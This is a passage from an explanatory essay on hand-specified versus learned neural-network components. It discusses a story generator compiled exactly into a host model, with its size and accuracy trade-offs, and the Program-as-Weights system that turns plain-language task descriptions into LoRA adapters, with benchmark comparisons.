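
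The new output is a small hand-specified component, since a person chose it for a stated reason. The harder part, recognising when a colon begins an emoticon, was still learned. LoRA adapters trained on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects than the hand edit, although Bushnaq and colleagues tried only the first editing method that occurred to them.

### An exact copy of a story generator

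A learned ability can also be transferred to another model without anyone interpreting it. The clearest example is Chawla and Dhiman's story generator, which they compiled into a conversational model. They had to design the generator around the conversational model's arithmetic.

That arithmetic is exact only for whole numbers up to 256, so every hidden neuron in the generator compares a sum of whole numbers with a threshold. The compiler can measure the sum from either end of its range, so the comparison stays exact as long as the range is no wider than 511. In the first layer, each neuron adds 24 values between −7 and 7, which gives a range of 336. In the next two layers, every weight is −1, 0 or 1, and each neuron has at most 500 nonzero weights.

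These limits, together with a window of only 16 characters, probably made the generator less capable. Chawla and Dhiman compared it with stories260K, an ordinary story model with 260,000 weights. Their generator has 5.7 million nonzero weights, about 22 times as many, but it predicted new stories less well, needing 1.145 bits per character compared with 0.894 for stories260K. The typical probability it gave to the correct next character was 45%, compared with 54%. Over 100 characters, that difference makes the real text about 36 million times less likely under their generator.

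The characters in the combined model's stories become inconsistent within a few sentences. In one story, a dog named Barnaby "wanted to find a new toy in his mouth". The model also takes up 18.1 gigabytes, though the host's 0.8 billion weights need only about 1.6 gigabytes.

In return, the copying was exact in the tests of 300 characters each. Another project, QwenPU, built a processor into a larger host and ran stories260K on it as a program. This took about 25,000 steps of the host for each character, compared with one step for the compiled generator.

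Most of this component is hand-specified only in the weakest of the four senses, as a copy of something learned. But Chawla and Dhiman designed one part themselves, a memory that records which character followed a short sequence the last time it appeared in the story. After "Barnaby" has occurred once, the memory can suggest "a" the next time the generator writes "Barn". The memory is a written algorithm that is correct even for names its designers never considered, except when two sequences share a storage slot. In short trial runs that did not use the final design, adding the memory reduced the loss from 1.379 to 1.274 bits per character. Training determined how much the generator relies on it.

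Copying the generator exactly doesn't mean understanding it by either of the standards in the online discussion. Someone with the 5.7 million whole numbers could work out the same next character as the computer with pencil and paper, but they still couldn't say why the generator gives a dog a toy, or which numbers to change to stop it. The tests compare the copy with the original, so the copy can get a perfect score even if nobody understands how either works. Someone would still have to study the generator to understand it, though its small whole numbers might make that easier than studying an ordinary network.

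### From a description to an adapter

*Program-as-Weights* (Zhang, Hotsko and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets people specify a component in plain language. A user might write "Classify if this email requires immediate attention", and the system turns this into a file that makes a small language model do that one task. Given "Need your signature by EOD!", the model outputs "urgent".

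Compiling a description takes about two seconds and has two stages:

1. A language model with 4 billion weights restates the task clearly and adds a few examples of inputs and outputs.
2. A second model of the same size reads the description and the restatement, and produces a LoRA adapter.

The second model doesn't choose each number in the adapter separately. For each type of matrix in the small model, the system has 64 learned patterns, and the compiler decides how much of each to use:

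adapter matrix = a₁ × pattern 1 + a₂ × pattern 2 + … + a₆₄ × pattern 64

This gives about 38.5 million numbers, which fit in a 23-megabyte file. To run the component, the user attaches the adapter to a fixed model with 0.6 billion weights and puts the restated task in front of each input.

Zhang and colleagues trained the compiler on 10 million examples that GPT-5.2 wrote, covering over 800 task categories, and tested it on descriptions that were not in its training data.

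| Method | Exact answers |
|---|---|
| Small model with the description as a prompt | 9.8% |
| Small model fine-tuned on the same data, without a compiler | 58.4% |
| Qwen3-32B with the description as a prompt | 68.7% |
| Small model with a compiled adapter | 73.8% |
| gpt-oss-20B with the description as a prompt | 85.5% |

The compiled adapters clearly make the small model much more useful. Their lead over Qwen3-32B, a model about 50 times larger, is less certain because the test resembles the compiler's training data. On 1,618 descriptions from real users, Qwen3-32B scored slightly higher, with 51.9% against the adapters' 50.7%.

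Although both are called compilers, this one works very differently from Tracr. In Tracr, the program determines what the weights do. Here, the user's text, "Requires immediate attention", determines very little. The compiler and the small model supply everything about signatures, deadlines and the meaning of "EOD" from their training, so the user's request falls far short of a specification.

The adapter is therefore not hand-specified in any of the four senses, although a person decided what job it should do. Ok and Lee's tables also began with a prompt to a trained model, but the output was sentences a person can check one by one. A user who disagrees with what an adapter does can only reword the description and recompile it, which may change all 38.5 million numbers.

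Zhang and colleagues also had a language model write ordinary Python for the same tasks, and the Python gave exact answers only 35.8% of the time. Of 100 task descriptions with four test inputs each, the Python failed all four inputs for 33, and the adapters got 63.6% of the inputs for those 33 right. This supports their view that some everyday tasks are hard to capture in explicit rules. But the Python programs averaged about 80 characters, barely two lines, and a coding agent with time to write and test longer ones might have narrowed the gap.
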